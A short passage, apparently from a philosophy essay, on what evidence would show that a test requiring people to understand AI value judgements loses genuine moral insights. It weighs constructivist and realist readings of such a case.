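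Better evidence that the test loses moral insights would require several AI systems, trained on different material, to independently reach the same value judgement, and that judgement would have to baffle people with differing values. After years of study, people would then have to endorse it, including some who stood to lose by it, and remain unconvinced by equally skilful arguments for the opposite. Constructivists could say that these people had worked out what their values implied, and realists could say that they had discovered a truth, but both could agree that the test had delayed something worth having. If the systems' baffling judgements instead conflicted, and each system could persuade people of its own, there would be little reason to think that people were losing insights by refusing them.
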